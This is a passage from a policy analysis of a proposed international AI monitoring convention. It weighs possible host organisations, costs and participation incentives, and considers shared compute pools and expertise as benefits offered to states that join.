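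WAICO could probably open an incident office fairly easily, because its Council can create subsidiary bodies. It also has China as a member, which the OECD and the network of safety institutes do not. But if it hosted a monitoring secretariat, American companies would have to send their most sensitive reports to Shanghai, and Congress is very unlikely to allow that. The United States and its allies might instead build their own secretariat, and each one would then monitor only its own side.

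Graylin's conversations in Shanghai are more encouraging than the agreement itself. Several of the Chinese people he spoke to said, unprompted, that they supported an IAEA-style international standard for evaluating the safety of models, possibly linked to the UN. They also doubted that the United States would keep its agreements. His contacts close to the regulators said that "safety" in China mainly means security and control of information, so he expects proposals about terrorists and hackers to do better there than proposals about AI escaping human control. Xi's speech at the conference may complicate that expectation. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies told DigiChina that it was Xi's first known mention of the risk of losing control of AI specifically.

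### The candidates side by side

States could also ask the IAEA, the model for many proposals, to do the work itself. It has inspectors, laboratories and decades of practice in protecting the information its members give it. But its statute covers only atomic energy, so members would probably have to amend it, and an amendment takes effect only after two-thirds of them have accepted it. An amendment they approved in 1999 to enlarge the Board of Governors had still not taken effect more than 25 years later. The agency is also short of money and in a bitter dispute with Iran, both of which could hamper a new AI department. It would be more useful for training another body's inspectors.

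| Host | Members | Mandate | Technical staff | Experience of inspection | How it decides | Handling of secrets | Washington and Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Secretariat | 193 states | Whatever members assign | Few AI specialists | Iraq, from 1991 | Assembly vote, two-thirds on important questions | Spying reports discredited its first Iraq mission | Washington opposed, Beijing in favour |
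| ITU | 194 states | Telecommunications | Engineers, few model testers | None | Mostly consensus | Little practice with developers' secrets | Both in, Washington wary of a wider role |
| IAEA | 180 states | Nuclear energy | Nuclear inspectors and analysts | Decades | Board vote | Strict and well tested | Both in, but neither has proposed it |
| OECD | 38 states | Economic policy | Analysts and statisticians | Peer reviews with visits | Consensus | Used to confidential tax data | Washington in, Beijing out |
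| Council of Europe | 46 states | Human rights, not defence | Mainly lawyers | Surprise visits to prisons | Mostly two-thirds votes of ministers | Prison reports confidential by default | Both out, Washington an observer |
| Safety-institute network | Nine countries and the EU at its founding | Test methods | The most model testers | Voluntary tests only | Agreement among members | Each institute's own arrangements | Washington in, Beijing out |
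| WAICO | 38 states | Cooperation, training, standards | Still being set up | None | Its Council | Untested | Washington out, Beijing the host |
| New agency | Those that ratify | Written for the purpose | To be recruited | None at first | The drafters choose | Rules could be written for model weights | Both could shape it |

No existing organisation that could host the secretariat can test AI models and also includes both the United States and China. Those that can test models do not include China. A new agency looks like the best option in theory, mainly because it has no track record yet.

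### The cybercrime convention and its borrowed office

A treaty can use an existing office as its secretariat instead of creating an agency, as the UN Convention against Cybercrime does. Under the convention, the UN Secretary-General is to provide the secretariat, and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime in Vienna does the work, as it already does for the UN treaties on corruption and organised crime. The General Assembly adopted the convention in December 2024, and states began signing it in Hanoi in October 2025. It needs 40 ratifications to take effect.

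The secretariat's duties are modest. It prepares the sessions of the conference, helps states that ask for assistance with their reports, and coordinates with other organisations. It does not investigate crimes. When one country urgently needs another to preserve evidence, it directly calls the other country's contact point, which every party must keep open day and night. The UN keeps an up-to-date list of these contact points.

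An AI incident duty could work in almost the same way. In the imagined Korean case, an official in Seoul would call the contact point in Nairobi within hours, and the secretariat would receive a copy for its records. This would cost little and keep most secrets out of a central archive. But it would fail if the official did not call, and a secretariat with only a list of telephone numbers would have no way to find out.

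The Vienna office has gone somewhat further with the corruption treaty. Two other member states, chosen by lot, review each member's laws and how it applies them, while the office organises the work and helps write the report. The reviewers may visit only if the state under review agrees, and that state also decides whether to publish the full report. Similar peer review could suit the national AI regulators in Trager and colleagues' plan, but it would not show whether a particular training run had taken place.

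The choice of host also affected who joined. The United States had ratified the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention, but Russia and China stayed out. Russia campaigned for a UN treaty instead, and both countries signed it in Hanoi. The United States did not sign at the ceremony. Human rights groups and technology companies had warned that governments could use the treaty's evidence-sharing powers against dissidents. Secretariats in Strasbourg and Vienna now serve separate cybercrime treaties backed by different great powers, and AI monitoring could easily split in the same way.

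### What a new agency would cost

Housing the secretariat in an existing organisation saves little time in negotiating the treaty. The UN General Assembly decided in December 2019 to negotiate the cybercrime treaty and had a text five years later, though the pandemic caused part of the delay. A host saves time after the treaty is agreed, because it already has premises, a payroll, legal immunities and people who know how to run a conference.

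New agencies have taken longer to open, but the time varies widely. The IAEA's statute took effect three and a half years after Eisenhower's speech. More than four years passed between the signing of the Chemical Weapons Convention and the start of the OPCW. The test-ban treaty's signatories did not wait for ratification, so its provisional secretariat began work four months after they created the Preparatory Commission. WAICO went from a proposal to a signed agreement in under a year, but China drafted much of the plan, which seems to leave out the difficult subjects.

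The options differ much more clearly in cost. The OPCW's budget is roughly €166,000 per post, including all overheads. At that rate, a 20-person office to run meetings and receive reports would cost about €3.3 million. Adding 50 engineers at twice the rate, to compete a little better with AI companies for staff, would bring the total to about €20 million, excluding chips. An inspectorate the size of the OPCW would cost four times as much.

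Governments can afford any of these sums, which are far less than developers spend on a single frontier model. The obstacle is that a hosted office depends on its host's finances. The UN is cutting posts under its UN80 reform programme, and the Vienna office relies mostly on voluntary contributions, which donors usually tie to projects they like. If the staff of an incident desk had to ask donors for money every year, they might hesitate to offend the United States or China. A new agency would have its own assessed dues, but members might pay them late, as they have at the IAEA and the OPCW.

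### Dividing the work

The drafters could divide the tasks among several organisations. A UN office could run the conference and keep the list of contact points, and approved national institutes could test models. The signatories could meanwhile fund a small preparatory staff to develop inspection methods, and turn it into an agency if they ever agreed on inspections. The UN office and the institutes could start work soon after signature, and would still be working if the negotiations on inspections failed.

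Information gets lost when the work is split between organisations. An institute that finds a dangerous ability in a model may not know that another country has reported three incidents with the same model, unless somebody has the authority to put the two together. In Iraq, UNSCOM and the IAEA divided responsibility for the weapons and had to share aircraft, intelligence and sometimes sites, with a fair amount of friction. An AI convention would therefore need one official, in whichever organisation, with the right to see all the reports and test results and to bring a case to the members without waiting for a state to ask. The head of the OPCW's secretariat can't bring a case without such a request, as the dispute over Russia showed.

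The drafters would also have to choose a city, which is a partly separate decision. An office in New York would need American visas for its Chinese staff, and one in Shanghai would need Chinese visas for its American staff. Either government could also try to eavesdrop on an office on its own soil. Vienna, Geneva and The Hague have hosted inspectors or arms negotiators from both countries for decades, under agreements that protect an organisation's archives from the local police but do not stop foreign intelligence services. A secretariat that held a register of the world's largest data centres would be among those services' first targets in any of these cities, so it should collect no more detail than its task requires.

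## Shared compute and expertise as reasons to join

The convention's secretariat can monitor only the states that join, but other states also benefit from the safety it produces. If inspectors in South Korea stop a company from releasing a model that helps people make biological weapons, Vietnam is safer whether or not it has ratified the convention. Economists call such a benefit a public good, and a group of scientists applies the term to AI safety in a statement printed in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. A government that expects to benefit either way may prefer to stay out and let other countries accept the inspections.

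### Why the twentieth state stays out

Economists who study environmental treaties show the problem with a simple model. In a version with 20 similar states and invented numbers, compliance costs each member 4 units a year in paperwork, delays and lost business. Each member's restraint is worth 1 unit to every state, inside or outside the treaty. With n members, each member therefore gets n − 4 units and each outsider gets n.

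| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 19 | 15 | 19 |
| 20 | 16 | – |

A state that joins gains 1 unit from its own restraint but gives up 4, so it ends up 3 units worse off than if it had stayed out, however many others have joined. If nineteen states have joined, the twentieth would get 16 units by joining and 19 by staying out. Every state faces the same choice, so none joins, and each gets nothing instead of the 16 units it would get if all twenty joined.

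Drafters can respond with a minimum-participation rule, under which the treaty binds nobody until a set number of states have ratified it. If the number is 20, a state that refuses gets 0 instead of 16. But the other 19 would still get 15 each by going ahead without it, so a government that holds out can expect them to change the rule. A minimum of five is more credible, because if one of the five refused, the remaining four would gain nothing by carrying on. Five states then join, and the other fifteen benefit without joining. The economist Scott Barrett reached a similarly pessimistic conclusion about environmental treaties in 1994, finding that large agreements tend to hold together without outside enforcement only when members gain little from cooperating.

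The nuclear test-ban treaty has the opposite problem. It cannot take effect until all 44 listed states ratify it, and its members cannot waive that requirement. The threat that the treaty will fail without a listed state is therefore credible, but it puts no pressure on a government that is content for the treaty never to take effect.

A members-only benefit can make joining worth more than staying out. If every member also received a benefit worth 3.5 units that outsiders did not, the twentieth state would get 19.5 units by joining and 19 by staying out. The first state to join would also be better off. Any benefit worth more than 3 units would be enough, as would a penalty of the same size on outsiders.

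This benefit has to be worth more to the states that receive it than it costs to supply. A safety test of a new model is a good example, since a laboratory pays for it once and can send the result to 20 governments. Payments between members cannot create the benefit. If 20 states each need 3.5 units, they need 70 in total, and a payment from one state to another adds nothing to that total.

The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer combined these methods. It restricted trade with outsiders, and it took effect only once at least eleven members, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals, had ratified it. In 1990 its members created a fund to help the poorer ones switch to substitutes. They planned $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. Both had joined by 1992.

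An AI treaty could likewise require ratification by states that host two-thirds of the world's advanced chips. This rule would make US ratification necessary without naming the United States, and which states were essential would change as the industry changed.

### Joining is not the same as complying

Once a state has joined, it must also prefer keeping its promises to breaking them in secret. In the illustration, a member that cheats saves 4 units and loses the 1 unit that its own restraint was worth to it. It keeps the members-only benefit unless somebody catches it. If B is the value of the benefit and p the chance that the other members detect the cheating and withdraw the benefit, honesty pays only when

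p × B > 3

If inspectors have an even chance of detecting cheating, the benefit B has to exceed 6 to deter it. A benefit of 3.5 would then attract all 20 states but leave each with a reason to cheat. If inspectors caught nine cheats in ten, 3.5 would be just enough to deter cheating. Better inspection lowers the benefit needed, while wrongful accusations raise it, because a state that expects to lose the benefit anyway has less reason to comply.

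The formula also assumes that members can withdraw the benefit. They can quickly close a computer account, but they can't take back training or count on recovering chips they have delivered. India kept its Canadian-supplied reactor after its 1974 nuclear test. If members want the benefit to encourage states to comply as well as join, they should supply it in instalments.

### Different countries, different prices

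Real states differ, so the next table changes the costs. It again uses invented numbers, and shows what a state loses if it joins and gets nothing in return.

| State | Cost of compliance | Value to itself of its own restraint | Loss from joining | What might make up the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI industry | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | Training, help with the paperwork |
| Large data centres, no frontier developer | 4 | 1 | 3 | Chips, access to models, a place in a joint laboratory |
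| Leading AI state | 40 | 10 | 30 | Restraint by its rival |

A country without an AI industry would have almost no AI activity to restrict. It would have to name a contact point, file a short declaration and pay its share of the budget. MIRI notes that even modest monitoring costs are a heavy burden for a small economy. It wants wealthier members to share these costs, and expects founding members such as the United States and China to do the most expensive work before smaller countries join. The treaty also benefits when smaller countries join, because companies could otherwise move forbidden research to a country outside it, and researchers could follow.

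No plausible pool of chips would be worth 30 units to a government whose companies already own most of the chips. But suppose two such governments are rivals, and each values the other's restraint at 35 units. If the treaty takes effect only when both have ratified it, each gains 10 + 35 − 40 = 5 units by joining, so both ratify. If each values the other's restraint at only 25 units, the total is −5 and neither does. Shared compute is therefore a reason for other states to join, while the decisions of the United States and China depend on how much each fears the other's AI and whether inspectors could confirm that the other had held back.

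### What Barbados proposed

The newest offer came from the AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026. Participants proposed that governments, companies and philanthropies give every country a basic level of computing power through regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models. The summit also issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI skills and infrastructure in the Global South. Xinhua's account of the proposal gives no size, budget or funder for the pools, and mentions no requirement that countries accept monitors.

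The organisers had not planned to negotiate anything. Before the summit, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said of the risk framework Guterres wanted to discuss there, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that Gill wanted countries to use the framework to build their own safety institutions. The pools are therefore a development proposal so far. Treaty drafters could adopt the idea, but they would have to add a requirement to accept oversight in exchange for access.

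French President Emmanuel Macron argued at the summit that companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security before they could sell in a market, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). This trade condition would put pressure on developers directly, whereas a pool of chips can only attract governments.

### The UN's fund and its network

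The pools resemble an older plan from the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. Its report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), recommended a global fund for AI and a network of training centres, with at least one or two in each region. The fund would pay for shared computing, testing tools, data sets and a library of models. The centres would lend out trainers and computing time, and place promising people in universities and technology companies. The advisory body compared this to climate policy, where poorer countries get help because the costs of a common effort fall unevenly.

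*Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (UN, 2025) describes a fund that would start with $1 billion to $3 billion. It sorts countries into five tiers, from those with hardly any computing power or specialists to those that develop frontier models. The money would go mainly to the lowest tier, where private investors see no profit, and would lift a group of countries by one tier within two to four years. Governments and philanthropies would provide most of it. Countries could receive grants in stages as they met agreed milestones, as they do from the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria.

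All contributions would be voluntary. One suggestion is that large technology companies donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. At the higher rate, the scheme would have to cover $6 trillion of transactions to raise $3 billion. The same UN report cites an airline ticket charge that supports Unitaid, a global health agency. That charge took almost two decades to raise $2.5 billion.

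At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres set the target at $3 billion, less than 1 per cent of one technology company's yearly revenue, UN Geneva (2026) reported. In November the fund was still a proposal. The network has advanced further. By the summit, 14 countries had nominated institutions, including China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*. No G7 country was on the list, so the governments most likely to have spare chips and experienced model testers had yet to offer any.

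Neither the fund nor the network was meant to win support for inspections. The advisory body left monitoring and verification to a possible later stage, if the risks grew. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) comes closer to a bargain. It proposes that UN members negotiate a single roadmap with six annexes. One would set up common tests and disclosure rules for frontier models, and another would provide regional computing hubs, shared data sets and a trust fund or computing credits. Poorer states could refuse to discuss the tests until richer ones discussed the hubs. However, the trust fund would again be voluntary, and the paper does not make a country's access depend on inspections.

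### What three billion dollars would buy

Suppose the fund reached $3 billion and spent half of it on computing. If half of the computing budget went on chips and the rest on buildings, power, networks and staff, $750 million would be available for chips. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 Nvidia H100s, that would buy 24,000 of them, or 4,000 for each of six regional pools. If 20 countries shared each pool, a country's share would be 200.

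The table compares these pools with a single large site, xAI's data centre in Memphis, which had about 200,000 advanced chips by mid-2025. It counts every chip at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The larger figure, 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is for the trillion-weight model.

| | Chips | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One country's share | 200 | 145 days | 48 years |
| One regional pool | 4,000 | 7 days | 2.4 years |
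| All six pools | 24,000 | 29 hours | 145 days |
| xAI's Memphis site in 2025 | 200,000 | 3.5 hours | 17 days |

All the pools together would have had about an eighth of the chips at that one site, and companies have built more since. The advisory body had in mind small and medium-sized models, such as one that advises farmers in their own language, and did not promise compute that even the richest countries struggle to obtain. A country could use its 200 chips to train a model with 8 billion weights on 210 billion tokens in about a day and a half, which would be a real gain for a university in Bridgetown or Kigali.

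A share of pooled compute would be much less attractive to Malaysia, whose commercial data centres are already far bigger than its share would be. The pools would appeal most to countries that give up least by joining. States with large data centres but no frontier developer, whose membership matters more to the inspectors, would need a better offer.

The money would also run out. Chips wear out and become outdated, so a pool that opened in 2027 would need a second round of purchases a few years later. The advisory body suggested that users pay moderate fees towards the running costs. Renting would spare a fund the purchase price but is still expensive. The advisory body knew of a company in the Global South that had spent $70 million on one three-month training run. The entire $3 billion would pay for about 43 such runs.

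### A laboratory on the model of CERN

Several proposals take CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, as their model. Twelve European governments founded it in 1954 to build machines that none of them could easily afford alone. Members contribute roughly in proportion to national income, and their scientists can work there. CERN's founding convention requires it to publish its results, so anyone can read them, but governments still pay, partly because their researchers get posts and experience and their companies get contracts. An AI treaty would also have to offer its members private benefits to keep them contributing to a public good.

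The comparison with CERN fails for a laboratory that builds frontier models, because it would need more money and more secrecy. CERN's members pay about 1.2 billion Swiss francs a year, so the $10 billion training run that Belfield expects would use up at least six years of those contributions. The laboratory also could not publish everything, because anyone could then copy the model weights. It would have to keep the weights, its main product, from most citizens of its member states, and governments would quarrel over who could use them.

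A laboratory for safety research would fit the model better. Its staff could study how to control advanced models, publish most of their findings and keep only dangerous details secret. Members would gain places for their researchers. But American and Chinese companies own nearly all the models worth studying, and if they refused access, the laboratory's scientists would be working on models a generation old.

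The advisory body preferred a "distributed-CERN", a network of linked centres in many countries instead of one campus. This is easier to agree on because no country has to send its money abroad. It also limits what the network can build, because exchanging weight changes during training can take minutes between continents instead of a moment inside one building. Separate pools of compute would be good at many small jobs but bad at one enormous one. Although this is a weakness for science, it helps a treaty that limits large training runs.

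### Models, training places and test results

MIRI proposes offering members safe AI applications and supervised use of the coalition's data centres for socially useful work. Sharing these centres would cost less than building new ones, because under MIRI's draft treaty the chips would already be in declared buildings with inspectors present. Some of the chips would be idle once frontier training had stopped.

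Access to frontier models could be worth more than raw computing power. When the US government restricted Anthropic's most capable model to about a hundred American institutions, hospital networks and central banks in other countries could not use it to find weaknesses in their defences, while attackers might soon have something similar. A treaty could promise each member's cybersecurity team early use of such models for defence. Many countries would first need to set up a team. Global Issues reports that Gill, citing the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, said high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six.

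Sharing expertise would cost less than sharing compute. If a year's placement at a safety institute cost an assumed $100,000, 200 places would cost $20 million a year, less than 1 per cent of the proposed fund. The secretariat could also lend its engineers to a national regulator for a year or take that regulator's staff into its inspection teams. With enough expertise, a country could assess a model itself and would no longer have to trust the company that built it or the government that tested it.

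However, trained people often leave poorer countries. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence asked roughly 70 experts what makes it harder for these countries to use AI for development. Weak infrastructure and lack of compute ranked highest, closely followed by the difficulty of keeping trained people at home. A fellowship in California might only help an AI developer there recruit. Placements followed by a funded job at home would cost more but probably achieve more.

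Shared test results may be the best members-only benefit because giving them to another member costs almost nothing. In July, the UN's scientific panel warned that poorer nations might be unable to build, inspect or audit the systems they depend on (The Next Web, 2026). Members could receive the full results of every test an institute runs under the convention, much as signatories of the nuclear test-ban treaty receive all its sensor data. Governments could then decide whether to buy a model for their schools or hospitals without relying on the seller's claims.

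Small countries could contribute expertise as well as receive it. According to the panel's brief for Bridgetown, quoted by allAfrica, models still perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. A developer in San Francisco needs Creole speakers to test whether its model refuses a dangerous request in Creole. Training a few testers in each country would make possible testing that the large institutes cannot easily do themselves.

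Urgent warnings should go to everyone, including non-members. If testers found that a widely used model could shut down a power grid, withholding that result would endanger members too, since networks cross borders. Members could still have exclusive access to the detailed reports, the test software and the help of engineers who know how to use it.

Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados wanted rights as much as resources. In Bridgetown, she was asked whether a frontier laboratory should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off the laboratory's models in an emergency. She said yes to both. A treaty could grant its members those rights at little cost to their treasuries, because the cost would fall on the developers and their home governments. For that reason, the United States might find it easier to concede a pool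 of chips than these rights.

### Could the offer spread the danger?

Shared compute could give members the ability the treaty is meant to control. A single regional pool of 4,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the point at which MIRI's ban begins, in about a week. Nuclear cooperation carried the same risk, as India's bomb test showed.

The usual answer is hosted access, in which the chips stay in a building that the operator controls and users send their work over a network. The operator can check who the users are, approve each project, keep records and stop a job that departs from its description. The trained weights can also stay in the building, and users can send questions to the finished model. None of these controls was possible with a reactor, which India could run as it liked once it was on Indian soil.

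Limiting each project to 100 chips for 30 days would also help, because the project could then perform at most about 10²³ operations, a tenth of the amount at which the ban begins. A determined user could still save the partly trained model and continue training it under another name the next month. Ten such projects in a row would reach the ban's threshold, so the operator would have to record where each saved model came from. Like every other threshold in FLOP, the cap would also become less effective as training methods improved.

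Hosted access carries political risks for the states that rely on it. A health ministry might not want to send patients' records to a data centre in another country, and its government would know that the host could cut off access during a dispute. Regional pools would ease the fear of being cut off if several member states governed each pool and none could close an account alone. Encryption that hides the data from the operator would protect patients, but it would also make misuse harder to notice, so members would have to decide which projects warranted it.

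A shared compute pool could also make inspection more acceptable. Because its members would own it together, no company's secrets would be at risk, and inspectors could practise there before entering commercial sites. Governments that had seen what the inspectors did and did not examine might be less nervous about admitting them elsewhere.

### Can a country get the same thing without inspectors?

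The benefits of joining matter only as far as they improve on what a state could get elsewhere. Renting 200 H100 chips from a commercial cloud company would cost a country about $3.5 million a year at about $2 per chip per hour, a common price in 2025. Few governments would accept inspectors in large data centres to save that amount. A ministry can also download open-weight models for free.

Other donors are competing for the same countries. China's World AI Cooperation Organization offers training and suppliers and seems to require no inspections. In 2025 an African summit resolved to create a $60 billion AI fund, twenty times the UN's target. The UN report cautioned that several such announcements lacked a clearly identified source of funding, and that 48 vulnerable states outside Africa might receive nothing from any of them. Even a small offer could matter to those states.

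The UN's fund might compete with the monitoring convention. It is meant to help the countries in greatest need, whatever they have signed. If it succeeded, those countries would already have chips and training, so the convention could not offer these as reasons to join. Drafters could make the fund's help conditional on joining, but then the poorest countries that stayed out would lose help over inspections that hardly concern them.

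It would be fairer to leave basic support open to everyone and reserve a second level for members of the convention. That level could include more computing time, detailed test results, early use of frontier models for defence and places in a joint laboratory. Countries could receive these benefits in stages, for instance after naming a national authority, registering their large data centres and admitting a first inspection. Commercial cloud providers cannot sell most of these benefits, and a rival organisation without access to the leading models could not easily match them.

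The United States controls much of what the second level would contain. Its companies build many of the strongest models, and even the chips for a shared pool in Brazil or Malaysia would normally need an American export licence. Other governments could pay for the training places and a modest pool themselves. For the rest, they would need the cooperation of the US administration, which rejects global regulation of AI, or of companies willing to provide it with the administration's permission.
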